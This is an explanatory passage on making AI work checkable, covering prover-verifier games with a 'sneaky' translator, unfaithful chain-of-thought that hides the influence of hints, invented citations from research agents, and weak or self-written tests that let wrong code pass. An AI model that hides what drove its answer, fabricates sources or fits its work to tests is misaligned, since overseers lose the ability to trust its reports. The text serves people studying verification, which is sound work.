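The helpful solver kept only about half of the improvement from training for correctness alone. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that its accuracy was 60%, compared with 80% for the solver trained only for correctness, a legibility tax of about 20 percentage points.

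That figure may be too high. The solver had to think and explain in the same text, and a style that helps a small checker may make it harder for the solver to find the answer. Kirchner and colleagues also point out that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more readable. But they used one set of easy problems with standard solutions, and the size of the tax on harder work is unknown. The method also needs known answers for training, which long reports and strategic advice seldom have.

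### Solving first and translating afterwards

Kim and Lee avoid the conflict by using two models. They train a solver for correctness alone and then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's rough work for a small checker. The translator also plays two roles. In one, it must keep the solver's answer and present it convincingly. In the other, it argues for a wrong answer, and it is shown the right answer so that it can avoid giving it. The checker again trains on the output of both roles.

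The translator gets a fixed penalty for changing the solver's answer, however convincing the translation is. If it keeps the answer and the solver was right, its reward rises with the checker's score. Their Theorem 1 states that the game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the checker accepts every translation with a correct answer and rejects every one with an incorrect answer, whatever the argument. Unlike Kirchner and colleagues' version, this game allows the solver to be wrong sometimes.

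On 1,024 school problems, the results were:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| The same solver with the translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary game, one model doing both jobs | 22.3% |

Accuracy barely fell with the translator, which is unsurprising because its main task was to copy the answer. The 22.3% probably exaggerates the translator's advantage. Kim and Lee stopped the ordinary game after four rounds but gave the translator eight, and the model in the ordinary game had no room to reason before writing its proof. The models were also small and old. The solver and translator were Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters, and the checker had 1.5 billion.

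Nobody tested whether people find the translations easier to check, and one published sample suggests they may not. In it, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds, the translator writes that the first day's number is 42 and the second day's is 3 × 42 = 126, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps and answers 126. A checker has to do the addition itself to tell which solution is right.

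The translator also has to write tidy arguments for the solver's wrong answers, which make up 43% of the total when the solver is right 57% of the time. This does no harm at the theorem's equilibrium, where the checker rejects all of these arguments, but a real checker will miss some. In training, Kim and Lee penalized translations of wrong answers that scored above average with the checker, but they penalized below-average ones more, so training still pushed the translator to make wrong answers look fairly convincing.

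The checker can instead do the translation, so the solver doesn't have to change. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite a finished proof as self-contained blocks of ordinary language. Each block states its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them, and the model then checks the blocks one at a time. In one olympiad proof, an early result showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The checker caught the error when the two statements appeared side by side in one block.

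On 16 research-level proofs, this method found 66% of the errors that expert referees had identified, compared with 54% when the same model read the whole proof at once. The share of false alarms was about the same. The test was small, with only 24 errors. On 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, a smaller model missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs. A translation can misstate the original, so Barkallah and colleagues usually add a round in which a model compares the two and corrects any differences.

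### When the written reasoning is not what produced the answer

A checker may follow every step and still learn little about why the solver gave its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning faithful if the prompt influences the answer through the written steps, and unfaithful if a shortcut from prompt to answer bypasses them.

Researchers look for shortcuts by planting a hint in the question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C without mentioning the remark, its written reasoning has left out something that influenced its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another approach, in which Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it to see whether the answer changed.

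Measurements of faithfulness vary widely. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models revealed their use of a hint in only 1–20% of cases. In 2026, Young tested 12 open-weight models and found faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9%, with training method affecting it more than model size. The two studies tested different models and may have scored them differently, so they don't show that reasoning became more faithful over the year.

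The difficulty of a question seems to affect whether a model's written steps contribute to its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites Emmons and colleagues, who found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, and Boppana and colleagues, who found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. When a model can answer a question without any written steps, it has more room to write steps that don't affect the answer.

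In mathematics, this objection has a good answer, because an argument's validity doesn't depend on what produced it. The checker in the dinner-table example could confirm an odd loop without knowing how the solver found it, even if the solver had guessed. Kirchner and colleagues therefore define legibility without reference to how the solver reasoned. They also suggest leaving the solver's scratch reasoning alone and training a separate translator, because pressure to make that reasoning look good might teach the model to hide its intentions.

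The reply works because a proof contains everything its conclusion depends on. A further fact can easily overturn good advice, but not a valid proof from true premises. Suppose the city's request for the pipe report had mentioned that the mayor had already promised new pipes. The AI system recommends replacement and supports it with accurate break counts and costs. If the promise swayed the system, it may have neglected the case for valves or left out evidence in their favour, and a checker who only follows the steps will find nothing wrong.

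The city could adapt the hint test by sending the request twice more, once without the mayor's promise and once with a promise not to dig up the streets. The facts about the pipes would stay the same, so if the recommendation changes, and the system gives stable answers to identical requests, the written reasons were incomplete. If the recommendation doesn't change, the city has ruled out only the mayor's promise, and the system may still have relied on something that nobody thought to vary.

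## Asking for citations and verified quotes

A checker can follow every step of an argument without knowing whether its premises are true. If the pipe report gives corrosion as the cause because a study found it in similar mains elsewhere, the city's engineers can't confirm the study's finding by following the reasoning, but they can ask the solver to cite the study and quote the passage it relies on. They then have four questions to answer about the citation, and a program can answer only two of them.

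| Question | How to answer it | Who or what can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Open the link or look the work up in a catalogue | A program, except where a site blocks automated visitors |
| Does it contain the quoted words? | Search its text for the quotation | A program |
| Do those words support the claim? | Compare the passage with each part of the claim | A person or a model, using judgment |
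| Is the source right? | Compare it with other evidence | Someone who knows the subject |

A citation can pass one of these checks and fail the next. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) gives an example from an American court filing. The filing cites a real case, Zubulake v. UBS Warburg, with the correct volume and page, but the words it attributes to the court do not appear in the opinion.

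### One medical sentence, checked four ways

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 synthetic clinical questions using sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Each model had to attach an exact quotation to every claim. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, from the 12th week of pregnancy, to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication. The checks go like this:

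1. The citation names a section of a guideline. A program looks it up and finds that it exists.
2. The quotation begins "should be counseled about the benefits of low-dose (81 mg/day) aspirin" and goes on to mention preeclampsia. A program searches the section and finds these words.
3. The quotation supports the dose and the purpose, but it doesn't mention the 12th week. It also starts in the middle of a sentence, so a reader can't see which patients the recommendation covers. The claim therefore has only partial support.
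4. Whether the advice is right depends on the medical research behind the guideline and on anything published since. A doctor has to judge that.

The claim may still be correct. If the guideline gives the starting week a few lines later, the solver had the right answer but supplied an incomplete certificate, which a longer quotation would complete.

### GopherCite

The founding design for this kind of evidence came from DeepMind. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built GopherCite, which answers a question in four steps:

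1. It sends the question to Google Search and reads the top pages.
2. It writes up to 64 candidate answers, each with a claim, a page title and a quotation. While it writes the quotation, the software can allow only text that continues an exact passage from the page.
3. A second model scores the candidates, and the system picks the best.
4. If the best score is below a set threshold, the system replies "I don't know".

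The scoring model learned from human preferences. Raters compared two answers to a question, marked whether each was plausible and whether its quotation supported it, and chose the one they preferred. The training data contained about 33,000 such pairs.

On NaturalQuestions, a set of real Google queries, raters found 80% of GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported, compared with 83.5% for the dataset's own human-selected answers. On ELI5, where Reddit users ask for simple explanations, the figure was 67%. Each test used only about 120 questions, so the percentages are uncertain by six or seven points. Much of the performance came from choosing among candidate answers, since a version of the model with only one candidate per question reached 50% on NaturalQuestions.

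Declining to answer the 30% of questions with the lowest scores raised the figures to about 90% and 80%. For every 100 NaturalQuestions queries, this means about 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, instead of 80 and 20. The user avoids 13 bad answers but loses 17 good ones, which makes sense only if a bad answer is worse than no answer.

GopherCite did much worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were true and informative. Since nearly all were informative, more than a third of the answers were false despite having support. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that the format encourages such answers. If no page states that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, the system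 has nothing to quote in support of the true answer. The same problem affects many negative claims, such as the claim that no American president was an AI researcher.

### Rewarding a model for repeating a trusted source

GopherCite takes whatever pages the search engine returns. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable by Design*, instead chose a trusted collection, Wikipedia, and trained models to repeat its wording from memory. Their method, Quote-Tuning, scores an answer by the share of its 25-character sequences that occur in the collection:

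score = (sequences that occur in Wikipedia) / (all sequences in the answer).

The model writes several answers to each question. A program pairs a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one of similar length, and training teaches the model to prefer the high-scoring one. This requires no human ratings.

For a small Llama 2 model, the average score on NaturalQuestions rose from 34.9% to 54.5%. The answers matched the reference answers slightly better than before, and results on four general benchmarks fell by only 0.7 to 1.6 points. On TruthfulQA, the share of true answers rose from 54.2% to 61.8%. Wikipedia's reliability probably explains this, though the results aren't directly comparable with those of the GopherCite test, which used different graders and models.

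However, 25 characters is only about five words. A model could copy "won the award a record six times" from an article on basketball and attach it to the wrong player without losing much of its score. Zhang, Marone and colleagues acknowledge that the score treats many short overlaps the same as a few long quotations, even though the long quotations would be more useful to a checker.

### Citations in AI research reports

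Models invent sources most easily when they work from memory. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, without web search, models invented references in 10.2% to 98.4% of responses. For the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%.

Web search reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten commercial systems. It counted a link as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this measure, the systems invented 3–13% of their links. The measure is approximate because the archive misses some real pages.

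Two of the ten systems were research agents, which search many times and write a long report. Together they invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the simpler systems. Google's agent supplied most of the two agents' links and invented 13.3% of the ones it gave. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems. The high combined rate therefore reflects Google's agent more than research agents in general.

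Dead links are also easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models an 83-line program for testing links and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and to below 1% for the other two. The program could not classify 10–20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors.

Exact quotation is also nearly solved when the model has the source in front of it. In the clinical test, 11 of the 14 models attached an exact quotation to more than 90% of their claims. Support was much less reliable, as these results for six of the models show:

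| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims that the quotations fully support | The same, after adding passages the model had read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

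For the last column, another model searched the guideline sections for the missing evidence and usually found it, so the larger models had not invented most of their unsupported details. Claude Opus 5 writes longer sentences than GPT-5.4, so each quotation has more to cover, but it did worse even on sentences of similar length. Telling models that quotations must support every point of a claim helped most of them but did not close the gap.

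On the open web, models have to find their sources as well as quote them. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents, 11 of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For those 11, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims.

Longer searches reduced the share of claims that were supported. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, that share fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The researchers suspect that models confuse facts from different pages as they read more of them.

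These figures may be too low. When the grading model was uncertain about a claim, it counted the claim as unsupported, and a link at the end of a passage had to support every earlier sentence that had no link of its own. The sample may also have been smaller than the 130 queries per model that the paper describes, because the reported success rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, which fits 30 queries per model better.

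### Finding where the support was lost

Inside a research agent, several models often pass notes to one another. Searchers summarise pages, researchers combine the summaries, and an orchestrator writes the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors in three open-source systems by comparing each model's output with the notes it had received. For each sentence, the method goes through these tests:

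1. Do the notes support the sentence? If not, the model made something up.
2. Do they still support it after the removal of every note without a citation? If not, the model relied on uncited material.
3. Did the model carry over the citations that the sentence needs? If not, it lost them.

If the sentence passes all three, the method moves back to the model that wrote the notes and starts again.

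Citations supported 58.7% of claims in reports from Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in those from MS-Agent and 7.1% in those from TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. In AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 70% of its errors concerned citations, and the rest were inventions. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were inventions, often a precise statistic cited to a source that did not contain it. Missing citations and invented statistics lower the same score, but only a missing citation can be fixed without changing the claim.

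Models that handled one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave AI-Q's orchestrator the original passages instead of the researchers' notes. On 50 queries, the share of supported claims rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, with no clear change in report quality. Telling the orchestrator to use only cited information worked about as well. The standard errors were around four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

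### Letting a model judge support

Judging whether a source supports a claim takes the most time, so designers often give the job to another model. In the clinical test, the model grader agreed closely with two human annotators on 70 cases, but it only had to compare a sentence with a few short quotations. Verma gave models a harder task. They read a passage of legal writing and the page or case it cited, then decided whether the citation supported the point.

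When Verma replaced a citation with one to an unrelated case, the models detected the error at least 93% of the time. When Verma changed only the page number, so that the citation pointed to a different part of the same case, the models detected 37–61% of the errors in court opinions and 52–83% in legal briefs. They tended to accept a page because it covered the right topic. Some of the altered citations may have been acceptable, since legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels only 84–88% of the time.

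Suppose that 20 of 200 citations lead to the wrong page. At Verma's rates for court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 would flag 7 of the wrong citations and 7 correct ones. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning would flag 12 wrong ones and 24 correct ones. A person who checked only the flagged citations would read 14 pages and miss 13 errors with Claude, or read 36 pages and miss 8 errors with GPT-5.4.

### What an accurate quotation can leave out

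A quotation can be exact and support its claim but still mislead. Menick and colleagues give the example of a study that sounds convincing until the reader learns that several others failed to replicate it. GopherCite's scoring model received only the quotation, so it could not penalise an answer for leaving out a qualification elsewhere on the page. Menick and colleagues did not measure how often such quotations mislead. Later tests of research agents don't measure it either, because they grade claims against the sources the solver chose.

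Suppose the city's repair log lists corrosion as the cause of 12 breaks and pressure surges as the cause of 30. A report could quote three of the corrosion entries to show that crews have repeatedly found corrosion. Every quotation would pass verification, but the council would get the wrong impression. The city could give a second system the same log and ask it for evidence against the claim, which is close to a remedy that Menick and colleagues suggest. Asking for a count of all the entries by cause would be even better here, because the solver couldn't choose which ones to include. That isn't possible for evidence scattered across the web, because nobody has a complete list to count.

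A source's reputation is only a rough guide to whether it is right. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) scored 1,517 sources that nine chatbots cited in July 2025. On a scale from 1 to 4, the sources cited by Qwen had the second-highest average for authority, 3.2, but the lowest for accuracy, 2.3. Invented links may explain part of the difference, because they got the lowest score for accuracy but could still score high for authority if they appeared to come from a respected publisher.

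### Links that readers do not open

Links can increase trust even when nobody opens them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. Some saw no links, while others saw one or five. Some participants were shown unrelated links taken from other people's questions.

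People trusted answers more when they had links, even random ones, though relevant links raised trust more. Five links raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked the links on only 9.8% of the answers that had any, and checking meant hovering over a link's number to see the web address. Most participants therefore never saw anything that could have shown them a link was random. Training a solver on ratings from such readers would reward it for adding links whether or not they supported its claims.

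Ouyang and Narechania observed 12 students who had been told to judge the accuracy of chatbots' answers. For every chatbot, the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of the references. Both experiments were artificial, and people with more at stake may check more often.

Even a few random checks can reveal a problem. If 5 of a report's 30 citations fail to support their claims, a reader who opens 3 at random has a 43% chance of finding at least one of them. Opening 10 raises the chance to 89%. Both figures assume the reader checks that each cited passage supports the whole claim, not just that it covers the same topic.

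## Turning reasoning into programs and requirements into tests

A quotation can support a figure that comes from a source, but not the many figures in a report that the solver calculated. If the solver provides the calculation as a program, the checker can run it. The checker can also turn requirements into tests, which run the solver's work on chosen cases and compare the results with the expected ones.

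### Letting an interpreter do the arithmetic

In *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) and *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022), language models wrote short programs instead of worked answers. An interpreter then ran the programs to compute the results.

One of the examples in *PAL* concerns a bakery that bakes 200 loaves and sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon. A shop then returns 6 unsold loaves. How many are left? A model answering in prose wrote that the bakery had sold 93 + 39 = 132 loaves, so it had 200 − 132 − 6 = 62 left. A correct program looks like this:

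```
baked = 200
sold = 93 + 39
returned = 6
left = baked - sold + returned
```

It gives 74, which is right. The prose answer gave 62 because the model subtracted the returned loaves instead of adding them. The sums in that answer were all correct, so the interpreter did not fix the mistake. A program with the same misreading would also give 62.

| Mistake | Answer in prose | Answer from a program |
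|---|---|---|
| Adding 93 and 39 to get 122 | 84 | 74, because the interpreter does the sum |
| Subtracting the returned loaves | 62 | 62 |
| Copying the 39 as 93 | 20 | 20 |

On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the model Codex got 72.0% right when it wrote its reasoning as programs and 65.6% when it wrote it as prose. Gao and colleagues then replaced one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell to 61.2% with programs and to 23.1% with prose. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the larger number barely changed the written reasoning, so the model's errors were mostly in arithmetic.

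Chen and colleagues report an average gain of about 12 percentage points, with some of the largest gains on questions about company finances. They also examined 198 answers still marked wrong on one financial dataset. The model had used wrong values in 47%, wrong logic in 33% and both in 15%. The other 5% seemed to be correct. Once a program does the arithmetic, the checker therefore has to compare each input with its source and read the few lines that combine them. Descriptive variable names make this easier and also help the model. When Chen and colleagues replaced them with letters such as *a* and *b*, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.6% to 60.2%.

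Models now use code for more than arithmetic. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that guessed a value from a simple case and tested the guess numerically on others. *Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When* (2025) distinguishes using code as a calculator from writing an algorithm for the whole problem, and attributes many failures to choosing the wrong approach. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), the model alternates between prose and code, and variables persist from one code run to the next.

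This freedom helps the solver but can make its work harder to check. The answer may depend on a variable that the model set twenty runs earlier, or on an unproven pattern that held in every case it tried. A checker can ask for one final script that starts from an empty environment and computes the answer from stated inputs.

### Work that a checker can rerun

The same demand applies to spreadsheets. The pipe report gives a replacement cost of $60 million, for 40 km at $1.5 million per km. In a spreadsheet with live formulas, the engineers can change 40 to 41 and check that the total rises to $61.5 million. If the total doesn't change, the solver typed it in as a fixed number instead of calculating it with a formula. The engineers can also see that a price of $1.8 million per km would bring the total to $72 million, well over the budget.

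A solver analyzing data can supply a script that regenerates every figure and table from the original records. If the engineers run it in an empty folder and again get 20 breaks on the old mains, they know that the number comes from the city's records. The number may still be wrong, because a script that matches repairs to pipes by street name could assign a break in a newer main to the old one beside it, and every rerun would repeat the error.

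A program can also replace a long list of decisions. Ma and colleagues had an agent assign 625,191 computing jobs to two data centres. The agent had to deliver a program that could regenerate the assignments within 120 seconds, not just a saved list.

An agent that clicks through websites or edits files changes the computer's state, so the checker needs a record of the actions and access to the final state. The system in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) logs what the agent saw and did at each step, and keeps the agent's workspace open until an evaluator has inspected it. If the task was to export a PDF with overdue invoices highlighted, the evaluator opens the PDF instead of relying on the agent's claim that it finished. To replay the actions, a checker also needs a copy of the starting state, because a live website may have changed since.

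### Tests as partial specifications

Rerunning work shows where a result came from, but the checker needs tests to find out whether the work meets its requirements. A set of tests is a partial specification because it defines what must happen in only some cases. A formal proof can cover every input, but tests need far less preparation.

An *example test* gives one input and the expected output. For instance, sorting 1, 3, 2 must give 1, 2, 3. Such tests are easy to read, but Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues point out in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* that a developer who overlooks an unusual case when writing the tests has probably overlooked it in the program too.

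A *property-based test* states a rule that should hold for all inputs of some kind, and software generates many inputs to look for one that breaks it. Maaz and colleagues illustrate this with a test that generates lists of whole numbers and checks that the numbers never decrease after sorting. As with the earlier sorting check, testing order alone is not enough, because a program that always returned an empty list would pass. The example test would catch that program.

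Some properties are useful even when nobody knows the right output. Compressing a file and then decompressing it should give back the original. A program that computes sines should give the same value for *x* and π − *x*.

*Fuzzing* feeds a program large numbers of random or slightly altered inputs. Often the only requirement is that the program doesn't crash. The test is much stronger if the checker can compare each output with a trusted program's output, as compiler researchers do with randomly generated code.

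*Hidden tests* are tests that the solver can't see, so it can't fit its work to them. The best-known examples come from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the solver receives a description of the problem and the code from before developers fixed it. Some hidden tests fail on the old code and pass on the developers' fix, while others check that the solver hasn't broken anything that worked before.

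### An agent that looks for broken properties

Property-based testing has been less popular than example testing because good properties are hard to think of. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, used an agent built on Claude to come up with them. The agent reads a program and its documentation, proposes properties that the code is supposed to have, then writes and runs tests for them. When a test fails, it checks whether the program or the test is at fault, and when a test passes, it checks whether the test could have failed. In one run, the agent noticed that its test was suppressing every error. After it removed the code responsible, the test exposed a bug.

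The agent examined 933 modules from 100 Python packages and produced 984 bug reports. Maaz and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 50 that excluded the reports a model had scored lowest. They judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be worth reporting. Of the 21 reports with the highest scores on a revised scale, 18 were valid. One was about a function in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, that sometimes returned negative numbers when it never should.

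The runs cost $5,474, or about $10 per valid bug if 56% of all the reports were valid. This leaves out the time people spent reviewing, which averaged an hour per bug in a later phase of the project. Since an hour of an expert's time costs far more than $10, confirming a bug cost more than finding it.

Confirming the bugs was also difficult. The two reviewers often disagreed at first, and one of the five bugs they reported to developers was a false alarm. The agent had found that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The developers replied that this was intended, because the function also supports an older calendar. Only they could settle whether the function was meant to always return a Sunday.

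### Testing the tests with planted bugs

A checker also needs to know how good a set of tests is. A common measure is the share of the program's lines that run during testing, but a line can produce a wrong result without making any test fail. *Mutation testing* measures directly how well the tests catch bugs. Software makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small planted bug, and runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of mutants on which at least one test fails.

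Suppose the city wants a program that marks a water main for replacement if it dates from before 1940 and has broken at least three times in ten years. The central line is `year < 1940 and breaks >= 3`. The engineers start with tests A and B. The table shows each mutant's answers, with wrong answers in bold.

| Version of the line | A: 1925, 5 breaks | B: 1980, no breaks | C: 1940, 5 breaks | D: 1925, 3 breaks |
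|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | no | no | yes |
| `year <= 1940` | yes | no | **yes** | yes |
| `year > 1940` | **no** | no | no | **no** |
| `or` instead of `and` | yes | no | **yes** | yes |
| `breaks > 3` | yes | no | no | **no** |
| `breaks <= 3` | **no** | no | no | yes |

Tests A and B run the whole line but catch only two of the five mutants, a mutation score of 40%. Adding C raises the score to 80%, and adding D raises it to 100%. The engineers should leave out mutants that behave exactly like the original. For example, `breaks > 2` gives the same answers as `breaks >= 3`, because breaks are whole numbers.

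Even a score of 100% doesn't show that the program does what the city wants. If the engineers had also meant to exempt mains with a new lining, no mutant would reveal the omission, because the program has no code about linings to alter.

### Tests that are too weak or too strict

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) examined HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. They raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764, and GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. They also found mistakes in 18 of the benchmark's reference solutions. One solution rejected 31 December 1999 as a date because it was missing a pair of brackets.

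Most of the extra tests added little. Liu and colleagues tried several ways of choosing smaller sets of them, averaging 11 to 14 tests per problem. GPT-4 scored 86.0% on tests chosen to run the same parts of the program as the full set, and 82.9% on tests chosen to catch the same planted bugs. On tests chosen to catch other models' wrong answers, it scored 78.7%, close to its result on the full set. A checker with a collection of real mistakes can therefore use it to choose about a dozen tests that provide most of the benefit of hundreds.

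In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks screened by experts. They had models write plausible but wrong fixes that passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 fixes that had passed before, about one in five, and the leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. One task required code to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 fixes without the conversion passed.

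New tests can also be too strict. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues found 53 tasks whose new tests depended on details of the reference fix. They corrected or removed these tests before the main evaluation, but any they missed would make the one-in-five figure too high.

OpenAI found the same fault in the original tests. Its engineers reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently, and judged that 59.4% of those reviewed had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, one set of tests called a function by a name that wasn't in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests required features that the description left out.

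In the terms used for certificates, weak tests make a check unsound, and overly strict ones make it incomplete. Which fault an audit finds depends partly on the cases it examines. Yu and colleagues started from fixes that had passed and found weak tests, while OpenAI started from tasks that a model had failed and found mostly overly strict ones. Because of this selection, the proportion of faulty tests in either audit doesn't apply to tests in general.

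SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, had similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 tasks are broken. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). This larger figure includes more than 200 tasks where they changed only the grading files. By their count, 141 tasks had tests for something the instructions didn't state, and 34 had tests that were too weak. On the 642 tasks they kept, the best system scored 99.4%.

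Their method of checking a repair would also work elsewhere. After one engineer rewrote the instructions for a task, a second engineer, who hadn't seen the original task or the reference solution, wrote a solution from the new text alone. The repair counted only if that solution passed the hidden tests. If a competent person follows the instructions and fails, the tests probably check for something the instructions don't state. The 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task.

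*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a safeguard for audits by models that takes fewer resources. Before a model can declare a test faulty, it has to produce a reasonable solution that the test rejects or a wrong one that the test accepts, and run it against the test. A model still decides whether the solution is reasonable, but a person can inspect the example.

### Who should write the tests

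A solver that misreads a requirement can repeat the mistake in the tests it writes, as happened with the hospital schedule. Suppose the solver thinks that "before 1940" includes 1940. It writes `year <= 1940` and a test that expects "yes" for a main from 1940 with five breaks. The test passes, and the city digs up pipes it meant to keep. This can happen even if the solver isn't trying to game anything.

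Such errors are common. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), which studies an agent that writes tests as it codes, most of the failed programs had passed the agent's own tests. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to software in stages. When an agent's last test run had passed, its work passed the hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. For stages that followed a failed one, this rate fell to 24.5%. When agents had both passing and failing final runs at the same stage of a task, their work passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time after a pass and 47.9% after a fail, so the agents' own test results were very weak evidence of whether the work was correct.

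Some of these tests can pass even when the code is wrong. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) describes tests that run the code but never check its output, and others that replace the code under test with a stand-in. But poor technique is probably not the main problem. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared more than 200,000 files and found about the same mix of strong and weak checks in tests by agents and by people, although agents' tests more often gave different results on different runs. Writing more tests may not help. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites an experiment in which asking agents for more or fewer tests made no significant difference to the outcome.

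The most direct remedy is to have someone write the tests from the requirements without seeing the program. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured the benefit by collecting faulty programs from five models, discarding those with obvious faults, and having the models write tests. Tests written after the faulty code caught 14% of these harder faults, and tests written independently of it still caught only 25%. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the difference.

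A second agent is independent only if it doesn't pick up the first one's misreading. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) warns that reading the first agent's code, explanation or tests can pass the misreading on. Two copies of one model may also misread a requirement the same way, because they share their training. How much a different model would help is still an open question. For the few requirements that matter most, people can write the expected results themselves. An engineer who knows what the city means by "before 1940" needs only a minute to write test C.

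In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) show how much an outside check can matter over a long project. They gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 requests, with each request building on the code left by the previous one. The agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of the chains. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from working code. Asking models to review finished code helped little, since their verdicts were right only 53% of the time.

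Cuadron and Gupta then used hidden tests to tell the agents when a request had failed, and gave them one chance to repair it. Completion rose from 51% to 59% on average, although the share of chains with a broken test also rose, by 3 to 9 percentage points. Agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes when told only that a request had failed, and between a quarter and a half when the message also named the failing test. But naming a test reveals something about the hidden tests, so a checker who names tests should reserve others for the final verdict.

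## Machine-checked proofs of mathematical results

According to the Collatz conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. As Paulson notes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), extensive testing has found no exception, but only a proof could rule one out. A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language.

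### How a proof assistant works

A *proof assistant* is a program for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language and checking them. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates Lean, the one most popular with mathematicians, to 2013. Lean's users share Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems. Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
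```

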